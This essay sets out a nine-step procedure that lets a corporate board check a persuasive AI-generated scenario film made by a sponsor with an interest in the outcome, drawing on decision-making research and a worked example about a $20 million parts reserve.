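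A model can rarely judge that from the request. An instruction to set a scene in a particular town doesn't show that the finance director grew up there. "Make this more captivating" could come from an honest planner at Fazer or from a supplier's paid accomplice, and a model that refused both would be useless for strategy work. Companies can also look for patterns of misuse afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company disrupted influence operations, among other abuses, between December 2025 and August 2026. A single film made for one board is unlikely to leave such a pattern.

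### Before the directors watch anything

A board has information that a regulator and an AI model lack, such as what its members believed last week and who wants the contract. The board can use this information in a meeting by following nine steps. Researchers have studied several of these steps separately, mostly with students, but nobody has tested the whole procedure on a board.

Part of it overlaps with *Before You Make That Big Decision*, a checklist that Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2011. It gives executives 12 questions to ask about a recommendation, such as whether the team behind it has a personal interest, whether the team has fallen in love with its own idea and where the numbers came from. The article cites a McKinsey study of more than 1,000 business investments, in which companies that worked to reduce bias in their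 decisions earned returns up to seven percentage points higher. This is a correlation, and it may simply be that well-run companies both reduce bias and earn higher returns. The checklist was written for ordinary proposals, so it has no question about what a film left out or how many versions the sponsor threw away.

First, each director privately writes down, a day or two before the screening, how likely each stage of the blockade is, how much it would cost and how they would vote now. Without a record, people can forget that they changed their minds. In a 1973 study by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, school pupils discussed the busing of children to achieve racial balance with a well-prepared student who was secretly working for the researchers. Many changed their views and then remembered having held the new view all along. A director could likewise leave the film convinced that she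 had always worried about blockades. Writing in private also keeps the chief executive's estimate from influencing everyone else's.

Next, the sponsor declares her interest. She says who paid for the film, what she wants the board to do, how many versions she made, how she chose this one and whether she tailored it to anyone in the room. The chatbot experiment suggests that such a declaration can matter a great deal, but it can also backfire. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this incentive, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The estimators didn't discount the advice enough, so their estimates were less accurate. A declaration can't replace the other steps, and someone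 other than the sponsor should check it.

Professional codes support this step but do not enforce it. The International Association of Facilitators asks its members to discuss possible conflicts of interest with a client before accepting work, and to be impartial about the content of a group's discussion. Futurists have professional associations too, such as the Association of Professional Futurists, but anyone can sell scenarios without joining one, so a code of ethics binds only those who choose to accept it. These codes tend to focus on duties to the client, and a facilitator could fulfil those duties to the head of procurement while helping her mislead the board. A good code for AI-generated futures would also give the facilitator a duty to the audience and to people outside the room who will be affected by the decision. A board that hires an outside futurist can write that duty into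 the contract.

### What goes on the screen

The third step is to mark every important element of the film as sourced, assumed or invented. The length of the last port closure might come from shipping records, the number of customers who would leave might be the planners' assumption, and the shift manager is invented. These labels belong on a single sheet that the directors receive after the film, because captions would make the film unwatchable. The sheet should cover causes as well as numbers, because ChatGPT's judgement on private control in the Swedish workshop would have passed any check of the figures.

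A person should do the marking, since a model asked to find sources for its own story may make some up. Nobody has tested whether such a sheet changes decisions. It may more reliably make the sponsor find out which parts of her film are true.

Fourth, the board watches rival futures made with equal care. Showing several futures is already a norm among futurists, and AI has made it affordable to give them equal treatment. Someone who doesn't share the sponsor's view should write the rival, which should have the same length, the same quality of sound and picture, and a character whose problems matter just as much. In one version, the ships keep arriving, the company has spent $20 million on parts that are rusting in a warehouse, and a manager has to tell her team that there is no money for new machinery.

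Recent events can still make one film more believable than the other, so a board shouldn't hold the screening just after a port strike if it can wait. Half the directors could also watch the films in the opposite order. If the two halves give different estimates, the order may have influenced them, though with only eight directors the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When the film is over

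The fifth step is to judge likelihood separately from the story. With the screen off, each director again estimates the chance of every stage, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and someone multiplies the answers. The directors discuss the cost only after that. Directors who doubt AI still need this exercise, because Ashkinaze and colleagues found that writing with the As-If Machine made a risk feel closer even to people with unfavourable views of AI.

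Multiplying the probabilities of the stages in one story leaves out every other way the company could run short of parts. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed several main branches, people hardly noticed, and experienced mechanics did little better. The directors should therefore add a line for causes that aren't in the film, such as a fire at an overseas plant.

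Sixth, someone has to argue against the film. In a 1984 experiment by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, students with strong views on the death penalty read two studies with opposite results. The students were less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if its results had supported the other side. Telling them to be fair made no difference. A challenger can similarly ask the board whether it would have accepted evidence this thin if an equally moving film had argued against the reserve.

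Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported in 2001 that groups thought more widely when someone truly disagreed than when someone only played devil's advocate. If the finance director already opposes the purchase, she is a better choice to challenge it than a colleague picked at random. She should also stick to a few good objections. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues found in 2002 that asking people for many reasons why things could have turned out differently can backfire, because they struggle to think of them and take the difficulty as a sign that there aren't any.

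The challenger can also run a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein. Everyone imagines that a year has passed and the decision has failed badly, then writes down why. Research from 1989 by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues suggests that people come up with more explanations when they treat an event as having already happened. The study didn't test whether those explanations were right, though it is often cited as proof that premortems improve forecasts. Imagining failure may also make it seem more likely, for the same reasons a film does, so the board should do one premortem for buying the reserve and another for not buying it.

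A debrief follows, in which the facilitator explains how the film influenced its audience. Telling people which parts were false may not be enough. In 1975 Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard told participants that they were good or bad at recognising genuine suicide notes, then revealed that the scores had been fixed in advance. The participants still believed the scores to some extent. The belief largely disappeared only when the researchers also explained how such impressions persist after the evidence for them has been discredited. A facilitator could similarly tell the directors that vivid stories make events seem more likely, and ask which of their estimates have changed and why. The debrief is also the time to check on anyone the film has upset, such as the director whose brother died at sea.

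The eighth step is to delay the vote, by a week if possible, so that someone can check the facts. Each open question needs a person assigned to answer it and a deadline. A government facing a real emergency may have only one night, but it can still use that time to check the most important figure.

Finally, the sponsor hands over the prompts and discarded versions, and the company keeps them for an auditor to inspect. Expecting an inspection may do more good than the inspection itself. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review that people think more carefully when they expect to justify their reasoning to an audience whose opinion they don't know. Nobody has tested this on people who commission films about the future. A dishonest sponsor can also avoid inspection by making her worst drafts on a private account.

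### Running the steps on the $20 million reserve

On Monday the directors write down their estimates. Like the planners, they give each of the four stages about a 60% chance, which makes a 13% chance that all four happen, and they put the loss at $100 million. Six of the eight would vote no. The head of procurement declares that she favours the reserve and that the film is the most alarming of forty versions.

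On Wednesday they watch her film and the finance director's rival film. Immediately afterwards, the blockade feels like a 40% risk to most of them. When they go through the stages again, only one estimate has changed. Several directors now think there is a 70% chance that the other shipping routes would fill up, because they remember a line of ships waiting outside a second port. The sheet lists that scene as invented, so they go back to 60%. They then add two percentage points for a fire at an overseas plant that would cause similar losses, which brings the total to about 15%.

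The film also claimed that customers who left during the blockade never came back. The sheet lists this as an assumption, and nobody in the room knows whether it is true. The reserve would prevent 80% of the loss, so if the chance of the loss is 15%, the reserve is worth $20 million only if the loss is at least $167 million (0.15 × 0.8 × $167 million is about $20 million). The finance department now needs to estimate, before the vote, whether the loss would be that large.

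By the following Wednesday the board has found incomplete sales records from the last port closure. They suggest a likely loss of between $150 million and $200 million, which makes the reserve worth between $18 million and $24 million. The procedure hasn't settled the matter, because the decision is close. The board might offer the seller $18 million or buy a smaller reserve. But directors who had trusted their feelings on the first Wednesday and assumed the higher loss would have been willing to pay up to $64 million.

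Without the film, though, nobody would have looked up the old sales records.

### Whether the procedure spoils the experience

Many practitioners would object that people cannot feel a future while filling in a spreadsheet about it, and some evidence supports them. In experiments that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic published in 2007, people could donate to a hungry girl whose story they had read, or to millions of hungry people described in statistics. Those who had first done some calculations gave less to the girl than those who had first answered questions about their feelings, but they gave no more to the millions. Similarly, a board that writes down percentages before watching a film about laid-off workers might care less about the workers.

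This is a good reason to keep the calculations separate from the film. The directors can record their estimates at least a day earlier, hear a one-minute declaration, and then watch without captions or interruptions. Everything else can follow the film. The declaration may still weaken the film's effect, since an AI label made readers less absorbed in some stories, but a sponsor with a good case does not need the full effect.

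The procedure may also preserve the interest in an issue that practitioners most want a vivid future to create. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that the As-If Machine mostly reduced the number of participants who felt the issue had very little to do with them. If a film makes shipping feel relevant to a director who has never thought about it, she will bring that interest to the estimates and the fact-checking. The donation experiments had no such second stage, and nobody asked participants to find out what the money would do.

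Time is a more serious problem. Two films, a debrief and a second meeting make sense for a $20 million purchase or a national energy strategy, but not for buying an office printer. A workshop that explores ideas without a vote afterwards could manage with just the declaration and the debrief. A board with only ten minutes should have its members write down their estimates beforehand, ask the sponsor what she wants and how she chose the film, and review the likelihoods again afterwards.
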